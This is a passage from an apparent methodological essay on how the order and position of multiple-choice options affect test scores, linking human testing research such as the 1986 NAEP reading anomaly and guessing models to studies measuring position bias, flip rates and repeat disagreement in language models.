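Zwick, Beaton and colleagues (1990) reported the results in *The Effect of Changes in the National Assessment*. According to Rothman (1990), in *‘Anomaly’ in 1986 Reading Results Is Reconfirmed*, they found that reading had declined slightly at all three ages between 1984 and 1986 and had returned to its 1984 level by 1988. They attributed most of the original fall to asking the 1984 questions in a different context. The quick recovery is also evidence against Chall's explanation, because a decline caused by years of different teaching should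 have lasted longer.

The conclusion was only probable, and Zwick and colleagues said the results were "not fully understood". The 1984 and 1986 versions differed in several ways, so comparing the two whole versions cannot show how much each change contributed. The anomaly is strong evidence that changing how a test is given can distort a trend, but weaker evidence about the effect of item order alone.

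The report advised, "When measuring change, do not change the measure." NAEP's later documentation explains that changes in the context of questions and in time pressure can cause unacceptably large errors when measuring small changes over time. Testing more students does not remove such an error, because everyone tested that year takes the changed version. A trend is reliable only if the test is given the same way each time. For the same reason, a model's new benchmark score can't be reliably compared with one from a different procedure.

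### One question per prompt, or several

The order of the questions cannot affect a model that gets each question in a fresh context. When the questions share a prompt, some of the causes of order effects in people may have equivalents in models.

| Cause in people | One question per prompt | Several questions in one prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Running out of time | None, if each reply has its own length limit | Possible if all the answers share one length limit |
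| Fatigue | None | No direct equivalent, though the text to keep track of grows longer |
| Practice | None | Possible, because earlier questions and answers act as examples |
| Anxiety | None | No clear equivalent, though earlier mistakes stay in the text |
| Clues | None | Possible |

Clues can be a bigger problem for a model than for a person. When all the questions are in one prompt, the model receives them all before it writes its first answer. The question about the average of "the 76 numbers" could therefore help the model answer the counting question even if it came later. When questions are sent one at a time, only earlier questions can give clues to later ones.

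There is little direct evidence on exam questions that share a prompt. The ratings of a business venture in *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research*, described earlier, show that sharing a prompt can change a model's answers, but not whether the order of the questions matters. To find out, an evaluator could put the same 20 questions in one prompt in several random orders, repeat each prompt, and also ask every question separately. The repeats would show how much the answers vary by chance, and the separate prompts would show the effect of sharing a prompt.

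Personality questionnaires come closer to this design, because researchers often give a model many statements at once. In *Revisiting the Reliability of Psychological Scales on Large Language Models*, Huang, Jiao and colleagues (2023) tested GPT-3.5-Turbo on the Big Five Inventory, which has 44 statements that people rate from 1 to 5. They shuffled the statements and put 17 to 27 of them in each prompt. They also varied the instructions, wording, language, labels and direction of the rating scale, for a total of 2,500 combinations.

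The five personality scores were fairly stable, with standard deviations of 0.3 to 0.4 across all the combinations. Huang and colleagues compared these with 0.7 to 0.9 among people and concluded that the model's answers were reliable. But the human figures measure differences between people, not how much one person's score changes between versions of the questionnaire, so the comparison is weaker evidence of reliability than it seems.

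The experiment also did not test item order separately. The order varied throughout, so its effect is part of the total spread, and in this sample it is unlikely to have moved the scores by more than a few tenths of a point. Individual ratings could still have changed much more, because each personality score is an average of 8 to 10 ratings. If nine ratings each moved independently with a standard deviation of 1 point, their average would have a standard deviation of 1/√9, or 0.33. This result for a 2023 model is weak evidence about the models of 2026.

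### The order of worked examples

The clearest evidence of something like an item-order effect in recent models comes from research on the order of worked examples in a prompt. In *Are LLMs Positionally Consistent Ordinal Classifiers?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) asked ten models from seven companies to rate 200 sentences from film reviews on a five-step scale from very negative to very positive. Every prompt contained the same 25 worked examples, five for each step, so an uneven mix of ratings among the examples cannot explain the results.

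Wang and colleagues put the examples in up to four orders, including from the most negative group to the most positive and the reverse. They counted an answer as changed if any order produced a different rating. In a separate test, they moved the examples from before the sentence to after it, or put half before and half after. The table shows six of the ten models. Its last column gives the repeat disagreement, the share of answers that changed when Wang and colleagues ran an identical prompt twice.

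| Model | Changed with the order of examples | Changed with their placement | Repeat disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 10% | 13.5% | 4.5% |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 12% | 17.5% | 13.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 18% | 61.5% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 18% | 32.5% | 5% |
| Grok 4.3 | 29% | 19% | 7.5% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 33% | 39.4% | 6% |

Some of these changes could be chance variation. For the tests of order and placement, Wang and colleagues set the models to always choose the most probable continuation, so they attributed every change to the rearrangement. But models that run on a company's servers can vary slightly even with this setting. The repeat figures come from a more random setting, so they probably overstate the chance variation.

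They still allow a rough check. With four orders, any of three later answers can differ from the first, so chance alone should change at most about three times as many answers as in a single repeat. For Llama 4 Maverick, that limit is 18%, well below the 33% that changed. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the limit is zero. By this test, order had an effect beyond chance in six of the ten models, though GPT-5.4 only just exceeded its limit. For the other four, including Gemini 3.1 Pro and Qwen3.7-Plus, chance could explain all the changes.

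A changed answer does not always lower accuracy, because the new rating may be the correct one. But placement did lower accuracy in at least one case, when Claude Sonnet 4.5 lost 26 percentage points with the examples after the sentence. The task also differs from an ordinary multiple-choice test because neighbouring ratings, such as "positive" and "very positive", are easy to confuse. The models replied with only one character and had their reasoning mode turned off.

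In further experiments with Qwen3-8B, a small model, Wang and colleagues found that the order of the examples mattered less when there were fewer of them. With one example for each step instead of five, the share of answers that changed between a random order and a negative-to-positive one fell by 17 percentage points, and accuracy rose by 4 points. With no examples, accuracy rose by 7 points. Combining the model's answers across different orders left its accuracy almost unchanged.

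Benchmarks with worked examples can have the same problem as NAEP in 1986. If an evaluator uses the same examples in the same order for every question in a subject, adding more questions won't remove any shift that this order causes across the subject. Using several orders would show how large that shift is.

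## What guessing with a position preference predicts for shuffled scores

The position of the correct answer matters most to people when they are guessing. A short formula based on this idea predicts how shuffling the options should change a score. It also shows that some early findings about language models would have looked much the same if the models had no position preference.

### A test-taker who knows some answers and guesses the rest

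Suppose a test-taker knows a share k of the items and gets them right in any order. On every other item, the test-taker picks letter j with probability g(j), whatever option is there. If a share c(j) of the keys is at letter j, then:

expected score = k + (1 − k) × Σ c(j) × g(j)

The symbol Σ means the sum over all the letters. For each letter j, c(j) × g(j) is the chance that the key and the guess are both at that letter. A language model is guessing in this sense if its choice does not depend on which option is correct, even if the choice involves no randomness.

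With four options and a quarter of the keys at each letter, a guess has a 0.25 chance of being correct whatever the position preference, because the four guessing probabilities add up to 1. A model that knows 60% of the answers (k = 0.6) and guesses the rest therefore has an expected score of 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.25, or 70%.

Now suppose 40% of the guesses are A, 30% are B, 20% are C and 10% are D. If every correct answer is at A, the score is 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4, or 76%. It is 72% if they are all at B, 68% at C and 64% at D. The placement range, the difference between the highest and lowest of these scores, is 12 points, but their average is still 70%.

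Published tests are much more balanced than that. If 30% of the keys are at A, 30% at B, 20% at C and 20% at D, the same test-taker scores 70.8%, and shuffling the options costs 0.8 points on average. If the shares are the other way round, with more keys at C and D, the score is 69.2% and shuffling gains 0.8 points. The formula for this difference is:

published score − shuffled score = (1 − k) × Σ (c(j) − 0.25) × (g(j) − 0.25)

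If either the keys or the guesses are spread evenly across positions, every term is zero. Shuffling therefore lowers the average score only if the published keys happened to be more often in the positions the model prefers, and the loss is small when the keys are nearly balanced.

People's guesses can be about as uneven as in this example. In *Misclassification Produced by Rapid-Guessing Identification Methods and Their Suitability Under Various Conditions*, people who answered 15 four-option items too fast to have read them properly chose B 30–40% of the time and D 10–20%. As a result, they were right 33% of the time when the key was B and 14% when it was D. In *The effect of domain and framing on elicited risk aversion*, people chose the middle option 33% of the time, instead of the expected 20%, on five-option questions they knew nothing about.

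### Lower scores without any preference

Some researchers use a stricter score that counts an item only if the model gets it right in two different orders. If the test-taker guesses afresh each time, it has a 1/4 × 1/4, or 1/16, chance of getting an unknown item right in both orders. The score falls from 70% to 0.6 + 0.4 / 16, or 62.5%, even though the guesses favour no letter.

Other researchers look for the best and worst order of each item separately. Four options have 24 orders, and a guesser is almost certain to be right in at least one and wrong in at least one other. The best-order score is therefore close to 100% and the worst-order score is 60%, a gap of about 40 points.

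Neither result changes if the guesses favour a letter. The key's positions in two random orders are independent, so even someone who always guesses A is right both times on 1/16 of the unknown items. For each such item, they are also right in six of the 24 orders and wrong in the other 18, which again gives a gap of 40 points.

The table compares three test-takers who each know 60% of the items. On each unknown item, the last one picks an option at random but then chooses the same answer text wherever it appears, as someone with a firm misconception might.

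| Measure | Fresh guesses, no preference | Fresh guesses, 40/30/20/10 | Same option in every order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average over all orders | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| Every key at A | 70% | 76% | 70% |
| Every key at D | 70% | 64% | 70% |
| Right in two random orders | 62.5% | 62.5% | 70% |
| Gap between best and worst order of each item | 40 points | 40 points | 0 points |

Only moving all the correct answers to one letter reveals the position preference. The two stricter measures are still useful because they show whether the model's answers to questions it doesn't know change with the option order.

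Strict scoring is also useful because, as orders are added, the score approaches k, the share of items that the test-taker knows. It would be 60.6% with three orders and 60.2% with four. The score misleads only when someone compares it with an ordinary score and calls the difference a loss of accuracy. *Reducing Order Sensitivity in Decision Models* (2026) avoids this by reporting "worst-case accuracy", the share of questions answered correctly in all the tested orders, beside the average accuracy over those orders.

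### Three early studies of language models

The best-known studies from 2023 and 2024 tested models that are now outdated, but the numbers are still useful for checking what each measure can show.

In *Large Language Models Sensitivity to The Order of Options in Multiple-Choice Questions*, Pezeshkpour and Hruschka (2023) tested two OpenAI models, GPT-4 and the older InstructGPT, on five benchmarks. They used the answer key to choose the best and worst option order for each item, and reported gaps of 13% to 75% between the two. The 75% gap came from InstructGPT, while GPT-4's largest was 53 points. No single shuffled version of a test would produce such a difference, because it would need to have the most favourable order on every item.

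The next table compares their gaps with those that unbiased guessing would produce. The guessing columns use each model's ordinary score to estimate the share of questions it knows, and the calculation assumes a fresh guess for every possible order of the options.

| Benchmark and number of options | GPT-4 score | Gap found | Gap from guessing | InstructGPT score | Gap found | Gap from guessing |
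|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commonsense questions (5) | 84.3% | 22.9 | 20 | 72.3% | 43.1 | 35 |
| Logical deduction (3) | 92.3% | 13.1 | 11 | 64.0% | 74.1 | 49 |
| Abstract algebra (4) | 57.0% | 53.0 | 57 | 33.0% | 70.0 | 89 |
| High school chemistry (4) | 71.9% | 41.8 | 37 | 44.8% | 66.5 | 74 |
| Professional law (4) | 66.1% | 24.8 | 45 | 48.6% | 50.6 | 68 |

On average, GPT-4's gap was 31 points, compared with the 34 predicted by guessing, and InstructGPT's was 61, compared with 63. The predictions were less accurate for individual benchmarks. On professional law, both models had much smaller gaps than predicted, so they must have given the same wrong answer in every order on many items. On logical deduction, InstructGPT's gap was 25 points larger than predicted. It was right in every order on only 24.6% of the items, yet scored 64.0% in the ordinary order. This means it chose the correct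 answer about half the time on the items that changed, compared with a third for a blind guess among three options, so it had some knowledge of these items but not enough to answer them correctly in every order.

Pezeshkpour and Hruschka attributed the gaps to uncertainty combined with position preference. As evidence for uncertainty, they reported that the gap grew with the error rate, but in the guessing model that follows from arithmetic. They also asked the models whether more than one option could be a highly probable answer, and the models answered yes for over 94% of the items where their answers had changed. A model that tends to agree with such questions would answer yes for any item, so this figure needs to be compared with the rate for items where the answers did not change.

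A different experiment gives better evidence of a preference. Pezeshkpour and Hruschka put the key and its strongest rival in two fixed places, such as A and E, and then swapped them. Without a preference, the swap should make no difference on average. For GPT-4, the swap reproduced 63% of the gap on the commonsense questions and 42% on logical deduction. However, they had found these placements by examining items whose answers had changed, so the effect would probably be smaller on new items.

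The title of the second study, *Changing Answer Order Can Decrease MMLU Accuracy*, seems to contradict the formula. Gupta, Pantoja and colleagues (2024) tested ten open models, including versions of Llama 2 and Llama 3, and reported that all ten got worse. They shuffled MMLU twice. For each shuffle, they counted an item only if the model answered it correctly in both the original and shuffled orders, and then they averaged the two results. This score can't exceed the original one, because an item the model got wrong in the original order never counts. It falls if the model misses any originally correct item in either shuffle.

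With four options and unbiased guesses, the score is expected to drop by a quarter of the error rate. The instruction-trained version of Llama-3-70B scored 80.3% on the original test, which predicts a drop of 4.9 points, and its score dropped by 5.0. The instruction-trained version of Falcon-40B scored 54.7%, which predicts a drop of 11.3 points, and its score dropped by 14.9. Across all ten models, the average drop was 9.9 points, compared with a predicted 8.1.

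Guessing therefore accounts for about four fifths of the drop. Partial knowledge could explain the rest, because an item adds more to the drop if the model gets it right in half of all orders than if it gets it right in a quarter. Shuffling could also cause a real loss of accuracy. Gupta and colleagues report that more than 95% of MMLU items listed their options in a logical order, such as 0, 1, 2, 3. Shuffling removes any help this order gives. A position preference could cause such a loss only if correct answers were in the preferred position more often before shuffling than after.

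The most dramatic result in the study is consistent with almost pure guessing. On the MMLU subject of moral scenarios, Mistral-7B's score fell by 77%, from 31.4% to 7.1%. If the model was guessing on the shuffled items, it should have gotten about a quarter of that 31.4% right a second time, or 7.9%. The same reasoning applies to the large relative drops in mathematics and other problem-solving subjects, where the models scored lower to begin with. Guessing predicts about four fifths of the average loss in these subjects.

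Alzahrani and colleagues found that several changes of format moved some of their 11 models by up to eight places in the MMLU rankings. The changes included using rare symbols in place of letters and cloze scoring, which uses no list of options. The team tested ordinary shuffling separately, on the three subjects they had checked by hand, which have 100 questions each. Yi-6B moved the most, falling from third place to ninth, but four of the 11 models scored higher after shuffling.

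With only 300 questions, luck can cause much of this. A model that scores 36% is guessing on about 256 of them. The difference between its scores on two random orders should have a standard error of about 3.3 points. Ten of the 11 changes were within twice that figure, and the exception was Yi-6B, which lost 8.3 points. The models ranked fourth to eighth started within 4 points of each other, so small changes in score could easily reorder them.

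The same study has much stronger evidence of a position preference. Alzahrani and colleagues moved every correct answer in MMLU to A, then to B, C and D, and all 11 models did better with some letters than others. Llama-2-7B scored 66.4% with every correct answer at A and 23.4% with every correct answer at D. But the average over the four letters was within 3 points of the ordinary score for all 11 models. Ten of the averages were lower and one was higher, with a mean difference of 0.8 points.

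The formula can also be used to infer preferences from scores. Llama-2-7B's average score over the four letters is 39.1%, which implies that it answered about 19% of the items correctly without guessing. To produce its four scores, it must then have guessed A 59% of the time, B 14%, C 22% and D 6%.

### When knowledge is partial

The same calculation fails for one of the 11 models, Llama-2-70B-chat. It averaged 59.2% over the four letters, which implies that it could answer 45.6% of the items without guessing. If it got those items right in any order, it would have scored at least 45.6% with every key at A, but it scored only 41.8%. A bias against A must have made it miss some items that it answered correctly when the key was at another letter.

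To allow for this, the model needs degrees of knowledge. Each option gets a score for its content plus a term for its position. The higher an option's total compared with the others, the more likely the test-taker is to choose it. Suppose an item has two options and being first adds 0.5 logits. The table shows how often the test-taker is right, depending on how much higher the key's content score is than the other option's.

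| Key's lead on content, in logits | Correct with the key first | Correct with the key second | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 62% | 38% | 24 |
| 1 | 82% | 62% | 20 |
| 3 | 97% | 92% | 5 |
| 5 | 99.6% | 98.9% | 0.7 |

The position term is the same in every row, but it has the largest effect when the choice is close. It also has little effect when the test-taker is confidently wrong. If the key trails by 3 logits, the difference is again 5 points.

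*Consider, Then Choose* (2026) describes this pattern in models that choose from up to 20 options, where order mostly affects which of the few top-ranked options the model picks. With a long list, a position preference therefore rarely leads the model to pick an option it ranks low.

In the simple formula, a position preference doesn't lower the score on a balanced test, because it affects only blind guesses. When a model has partial knowledge, a strong preference can override that knowledge and lower the score even if the keys are perfectly balanced. With a lead of 1 logit and no position term, the test-taker in the table would be right 73% of the time. The position term of 0.5 logits reduces this to 72%, the average of 82% and 62%, and a term of 2 logits would reduce it to 61%. Shuffling neither causes nor removes this loss, which is just as large in the published order if its keys are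 also balanced.

### A position term for each of 189 models

Test researchers have a standard way to model the choice between several options. In 1972, R. D. Bock proposed the nominal response model, which extends the idea behind the Rasch formula from right and wrong answers to every option:

probability of an option = exp(a × ability + c) / the sum of the same expression over all the options

Each option has its own c, which is its general attractiveness, and its own a, which is how this attractiveness changes with ability. A distractor that appeals mainly to weak test-takers has a lower a than the key.

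Fei, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Every Wrong Answer Counts*, adapted Bock's formula to language models in August 2026. They used the answers of 189 models, released between 2019 and May 2026, to 31,554 items from 14 benchmarks. For each item, they recorded the probabilities that a model gave to the option letters when it had to answer immediately, without written reasoning. They then replaced the expression inside exp with:

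s × (a × ability + c + δ)

The term δ is the language model's preference for the position where the option appears. Each language model has its own δ for each position, whereas Hohensinn and Baghaei's position terms were the same for all candidates. The factor s describes how strongly the language model concentrates its probability on the options it prefers.

Fei and colleagues also added a second set of position preferences as a fallback for hard items. As an item becomes harder relative to a language model's ability, the formula gives more weight to these preferences and less to the options' content. They play much the same role as g(j) in the simple guessing model.

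The δ term improved the formula's predictions only slightly. Fei and colleagues fitted the formula to four fifths of the answers and predicted the rest, repeating this for each fifth. With δ, they correctly predicted which option a model would favour 70.70% of the time, compared with 70.56% without it. They also predicted whether answers would be right or wrong. Log-loss, a penalty for giving a low probability to what happens, was 0.3542 for those predictions with δ and 0.3568 without it.

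The small loss from removing δ alone probably understates how much position contributes, because the fallback pattern remains in the formula, also depends on position, and can partly make up for the missing δ. Removing any one of the three additions (δ, s or the fallback pattern) led to a loss of less than 0.3 percentage points, but removing all three led to a loss of 5 points.

A more basic problem is that the items appeared in only one order, and measuring a preference shared by all the models requires moving the options. Fei and colleagues deliberately used one order because running every model on reordered items is expensive. Differences between models can still reveal a preference, for example if one model chooses A more often than others of similar ability. But if all 189 models leaned towards A, the formula could fit their answers almost equally well with a preference for A or with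 more attractive options at A.

### Four predictions

The guessing model and its partial-knowledge version give four predictions for language models. Each has a result that would count against it.

| Prediction | What would count against it |
|---|---|
| Reordering changes answers mainly on uncertain items | Answers change just as often when one option is far ahead of the rest |
| The placement range shrinks as accuracy rises towards 100% | Models that are nearly always right still have wide ranges |
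| Shuffling leaves the average unchanged if the published keys are already balanced | Most models score clearly lower once the options are shuffled |
| Order effects are no larger on published items than on unseen items of equal difficulty | Published items have larger effects, especially in their original order |

If a model guesses from partial knowledge, shuffling the options should change its answer more often on items where it is uncertain. Researchers can test this by checking whether answers change more often when the probabilities of the two leading options are close. *One Bias Score, Two Factors* found that they do, even among items that a model got wrong in every order.

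The simple formula also gives the size of the placement range, which is (1 − k) multiplied by the difference between the guessing rates for the most and least favoured letters. If a model guesses the four letters at rates of 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%, its range is 12 points when it averages 70% and 2.4 points when it averages 94%. A narrower range in a better model therefore doesn't by itself show that its preference has weakened, because the model may have the same preference but guess less often.

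The two versions of the guessing model can differ at low accuracy. In the simple formula, a weaker AI model always guesses more, so its range of shuffled scores keeps growing. With partial knowledge, a weak model may be confidently wrong on many items, and position would then change few of its answers. *Bits or permutations?* (2026) reports that Tamba tested four models in July 2026 and could detect a position bias only when accuracy was roughly between 60% and 95%. The upper limit fits both versions, but the lower limit fits only the version with partial knowledge.

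Testing the prediction about averages requires an ordinary score for each order, because a score that counts only items answered correctly in several orders falls regardless. Individual models' scores should also change in both directions, since only some models will prefer the positions where the published key puts the correct answer more often. In *Seeing Is Locating* (2026), a study of models that identify images, open-weight models scored between 0.9 points lower and 1.3 points higher in the original order than in shuffled ones. GPT-6 Luna, by contrast, scored higher in the original order in all four comparisons, by 1.1 to 1.5 points.

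Small advantages of this kind motivate the prediction about unseen items. A preference for a letter applies to any item, whether or not it was in the training data. If an AI model does better on a published item only in its original order, it may have learned that arrangement, which the guessing model does not allow for. The published and unseen items must be equally difficult for this comparison, because new items are often harder, and that alone would make their order effects larger.

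### One test-taker is not a population

A serious objection to using human results in this way is that the estimates for people are averages over thousands of candidates, whose preferences may differ and partly cancel. A language model is a single test-taker, so its preference is not reduced by averaging with others.

Suppose half the candidates in an exam guess A, B, C and D in the proportions 40/30/20/10 and the other half in the proportions 10/20/30/40. Together, their guesses fall on each letter 25% of the time. If every candidate knows 60% of the items, researchers would find no average effect of key position, even though each candidate has a placement range of 12 points. The difference of about 2 points between key positions in Colombia is therefore compatible with much stronger preferences in individual applicants.

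The results from Alzahrani and colleagues show how much averaging across models can hide the effect of answer placement. The placement ranges of their 11 models averaged 22 points. Treating the models as a small population and averaging their scores for each letter gives 50.1% with every key at A, 59.6% at B, 61.7% at C and 51.6% at D. These averages span 11.6 points, about half the average range for a single model.

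This average has the same shape as the middle preference that Attali and Bar-Hillel found in people. The resemblance may be accidental, because six of the 11 models belong to the Llama 2 family and their best positions differ. Llama-2-7B did best when the correct answer was at A, its chat version at B and the other four at C. The range is still several times larger than in the Iranian or Colombian exams, so averaging explains only part of the difference between people and these older models.

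The objection also applies to the earlier comparison between LLaMA-30B and the Iranian candidates, which set one model against the average of 21,641 people. It would be fairer to compare individual models with individual people, or a varied group of models with a group of people.

An individual person's position preference is hard to measure, however. Someone with no position preference who guesses on 24 questions of a 60-question exam should choose each letter about six times. The share of those guesses that fall on A has a standard error of almost 9 percentage points, so even a true preference of 40% would often go unnoticed. A model that guesses on 40% of MMLU's 14,042 test questions makes more than 5,600 guesses, which reduces the standard error to about 0.6 points. Researchers have begun to treat guessing as a trait that varies between people, as in *Modeling person guessing as a random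 effect*, but that trait is how much a person guesses and doesn't include which position the person prefers.

The four predictions still largely hold despite this objection, because they all follow from the behaviour of a single test-taker. The human data cannot be used to determine how strong a model's preference is or which letter it favours. Asking more questions does not make a model's preference cancel out, and only balanced answer keys remove the advantage it can give.

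## How often models change their answer, and whether they favour a letter

Reordering the options may change a model's answer because the model favours a letter, or because it is unsure and chooses a different option each time, with no pattern in the letters. Many "position bias" scores combine these two causes. *One Bias Score, Two Factors* (Ok, Park and Lee) showed how to separate them exactly, which makes the measurements on models from 2025 and 2026 easier to interpret.

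### Separating changed answers from a favoured letter

The first step is to ask the model each item once in every rotation of its options. Each rotation moves the last option to the top and the others down one place, so every option appears once at each letter. The table shows the four rotations of the counting item and the answers of two imaginary models.

| Options at A, B, C, D | Model that always chooses 76 | Model that always answers A |
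|---|---|---|
| 75, 76, 22, 23 | B | A (75) |
| 23, 75, 76, 22 | C | A (23) |
| 22, 23, 75, 76 | D | A (22) |
| 76, 22, 23, 75 | A | A (76) |

The model that always chooses 76 uses each letter once, and so would a model that always chose the wrong answer 22. A model can use some letters more than others only if its answer changes.

The flip rate is the share of items on which the model's chosen option, identified by its text, changes across the rotations. The positional skew is the standard deviation of the four letters' shares of the answers to those items. It is zero if the answers are spread evenly across the letters and 0.433 if they all fall on one. An evaluator can calculate both measures without knowing the correct answers.

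The answers to the other items always fall evenly, 25% on each letter. For any letter, therefore:

share of all answers = (1 − flip rate) × 0.25 + flip rate × share of flipping answers

Subtracting 0.25 from both sides gives:

share of all answers − 0.25 = flip rate × (share of flipping answers − 0.25)

Mixing in the stable items brings every letter's share closer to 25% by the same factor, so the standard deviation shrinks by that factor too:

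spread of all answers = flip rate × positional skew

Suppose 30% of items flip, and the answers to them are split 40/30/20/10.

| Items | A | B | C | D | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flipping (30%) | 40% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 0.112 |
| Stable (70%) | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% | 0 |
| All | 29.5% | 26.5% | 23.5% | 20.5% | 0.034 |

A model that flips on 60% of items and splits those answers 32.5/27.5/22.5/17.5 has the same overall spread. It changes its answer twice as often but has half the skew. Ok, Park and Lee found a similar contrast between real models. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct on a test of everyday physics and the much smaller Llama-3.2-3B on a test of logic had nearly the same spread, although one flipped on few items with a strong skew and the other flipped on many with a weak skew.

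The flip rate also limits the placement range, because a model gets a stable item right in every rotation or wrong in every rotation. Only items that flip can make the score depend on where the key is. If 5% of items flip, moving every key to the same letter cannot change the score by more than 5 percentage points.

### Accuracy and flips in 41 open models

Ok, Park and Lee tested 41 versions of open models from seven families, including Llama 3, Qwen3 and Gemma 2, on 12 benchmarks with two, four or ten options. The largest model has 72 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading open models of 2026. The researchers took the letter with the highest probability as the model's answer. This method should give the same answer each time for the same prompt, so any change in the answer after the options are reordered comes from the new order.

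More accurate models flipped less often. The rank correlation between accuracy and flip rate was −0.95, where −1 would mean exactly opposite rankings. The correlation between accuracy and skew was only −0.33. Accuracy therefore predicts how often a model changes its answers much better than it predicts how strongly the model favours a letter.

Flips were concentrated on items where the model's two most probable options had similar probabilities. The gap between those probabilities was smaller for a randomly chosen flipping item than for a randomly chosen stable one about 85% of the time in the typical case (a median AUC of 0.85). The gap that Ok, Park and Lee measured came from the original order, and the answer in that order also helps decide whether an item counts as flipping. When they left that answer out of the count, the AUC fell only from 0.87 to 0.82 on the benchmarks with at least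 three options. Among items that a model got wrong in every order, the AUC was 0.76. These results support the prediction that reordering mainly changes uncertain answers, and they show that differences in item difficulty don't fully explain the pattern.

For example, Phi-3-mini, a small model, was asked which type of energy a radiator gives off, with the options heat, light, solar and electrical. It answered A in all four rotations of the options, so it was right only when heat came first. In the other three, it still gave heat a probability of 32% to 44%. The model had learned something about the answer, but not enough to outweigh its bias towards A.

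### How accuracy limits the number of flips

Part of the link between accuracy and flips is arithmetic. Suppose a model answers 100 four-option items in four rotations and is right 90% of the time. It has given 40 wrong answers out of 400. Every flipping item accounts for at least one of them, because two different answers cannot both be right, so at most 40 items can flip. In general:

flip rate ≤ number of options × (1 − accuracy)

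At 95% accuracy, the cap for four options is 20%. At 75% or below, it is 100% and so has no effect.

The researchers Ok, Park and Lee tested how much of the correlation comes from this cap. They divided each flip rate by its cap, then shuffled the resulting fractions among the models and benchmarks, which removes any link with accuracy except the cap itself. On four-option tests where the cap applied, the correlation was −0.94 in the real data and −0.95 in the shuffled data, so the cap alone could explain it. Where accuracy was 75% or lower, the correlation was −0.88 in the real data and zero in the shuffled data. When they measured accuracy and flips on separate sets of items, the correlation was still −0.94.

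The cap therefore does not fully explain the correlation, but it could do so among the more accurate models, which are the most relevant to current systems.

The guessing model also predicts a close link between flip rate and error rate that does not depend on the cap. Someone who guesses afresh in each of four rotations changes answer on 63 out of 64 unknown items. The flip rate should then be about 1.3 times the error rate, or 13% at 90% accuracy, well below the cap of 40%.

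*Bits or permutations?* has enough detail for a closer test of the guessing model. Khan and colleagues gave two small models, Qwen3-0.6B and Qwen3-1.7B, 1,200 questions in eight orders each. The models averaged 49.4% and 67.4%. The predictions below assume that a model guesses afresh in each order when it doesn't know the answer. Whether those guesses favour a letter affects only the second row, and only slightly.

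| Share of questions | 0.6B, predicted | 0.6B, found | 1.7B, predicted | 1.7B, found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers differ between two orders | 51% | 42% | 33% | 28% |
| Answers differ somewhere in the eight orders | 67% | 77% | 43% | 55% |

Reordering the options changed the answers to more questions than blind guessing predicts, but it changed each of those answers less often than predicted. We would expect this if the models had partial knowledge, because they would lean towards one option on many questions and only some orders would change their answer.

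The table also shows why flip rates are comparable only when researchers use the same number of orders. When Ok, Park and Lee ran eight of their models on all 24 orders of four options, the average flip rate rose to 47.2%, from 37.7% with the four rotations, although the ranking of the models hardly changed.

These flips had a large effect on the scores of the 41 open models. The placement range averaged 16.7 points on benchmarks with at least three options, and which of two models scored higher depended on the rotation in 15.4% of comparisons. A correction can narrow the placement range without reducing the number of flips, so an evaluator needs to know both.

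### When the same prompt gives a different answer

When a model runs on a company's servers, some answers change even if the prompt stays the same, so a flip rate means little without the repeat disagreement. Researchers Ok, Park and Lee tested three OpenAI models on 535 MMLU items from five subjects, asking for a one-letter reply. They used all four rotations of the answer options and sent the original order twice.

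| Model | Changed between the original and another order | Changed when the same prompt was repeated | Changed somewhere in the four rotations |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-6.1-sol | 1.6% | 1.7% | 3.6% |
| gpt-5.6-terra | 6.7% | 6.2% | 11.6% |
| gpt-6-luna | 21.0% | 16.8% | 34.2% |

The first two columns can be compared fairly because both compare two answers. The last column is higher partly because four answers have more chances to differ than two. Reporting only the 34.2% for gpt-6-luna might make readers think that reordering had changed a third of its answers, when repeating the prompt without reordering already changed half that many.

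Only gpt-6-luna changed its answers more often when the options were reordered than when the question was repeated by a margin that chance is unlikely to explain. The 4.2-point difference is an order effect in a recent model, but much smaller than the flip rate suggests. For gpt-6.1-sol, each percentage represents about nine items, so an order effect of one point could easily go unnoticed.

Ok, Park and Lee found no letter preference in any of the three models, using a deliberately cautious test. The same test found uneven use of letters in nearly two fifths of the combinations of open model and benchmark. With 535 items, the usual form of the test detects a preference only if a letter's share is at least about 7 percentage points away from 25%. Even if gpt-6.1-sol had chosen A every time on the items where its answer changed, A's share would have risen by only 2.7 points, so the test could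 not have detected a preference of any strength in this model.

The result is more informative for gpt-6-luna, which changed its answer often, on about 183 items. Its positional skew was 0.011, a tenth of that in the 40/30/20/10 example, so its changing answers were spread almost evenly across the four letters, with no clear favourite.

In *Medmarks*, Warner, Grandhi and colleagues (2026) tested 61 models on a large collection of medical benchmarks. They ran most of the multiple-choice tests three times, once with the options in their original order and twice with them shuffled, and recorded the gap between the highest and lowest scores. Smaller models generally had larger gaps. The researchers also repeated M-ARC, a small benchmark, on three leading models with the option order fixed.

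| Model | Gap with shuffled options | Gap with the order fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 11 points | 2 points |
| GPT-5.1 | 5 points | 3 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5 points | 2 points |

Warner and colleagues concluded that reordering affected Grok 4 more than random variation did. This is plausible, but the evidence is weaker than it appears. They ran the check because Grok 4 had already shown an unusually large gap on M-ARC, and an extreme result on a small test tends to be less extreme the next time, whatever the cause. More shuffled runs would show whether the 11-point gap was typical. The gaps also don't show whether Grok 4 favours a position, because random shuffling doesn't put all the correct answers in one position.

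### Moving every correct answer to the same letter

Li and colleagues measured preference directly by comparing placement ranges on MMLU for eight models, with and without worked examples and written reasoning. They also tested Chinese, Arabic, Japanese and Spanish translations, always with written reasoning and no examples. The table gives the placement ranges in percentage points. The last column shows the average of the four translations, with the lowest and highest in brackets.

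| Model | Direct answer | Direct, 5 examples | Reasoning | Reasoning, 5 examples | Reasoning, other languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 15.3 | 56.9 | 5.1 | 5.5 | 18.1 (12.8–20.1) |
| Qwen3-8B | 6.6 | 6.2 | 5.0 | 3.7 | 9.2 (6.6–12.8) |
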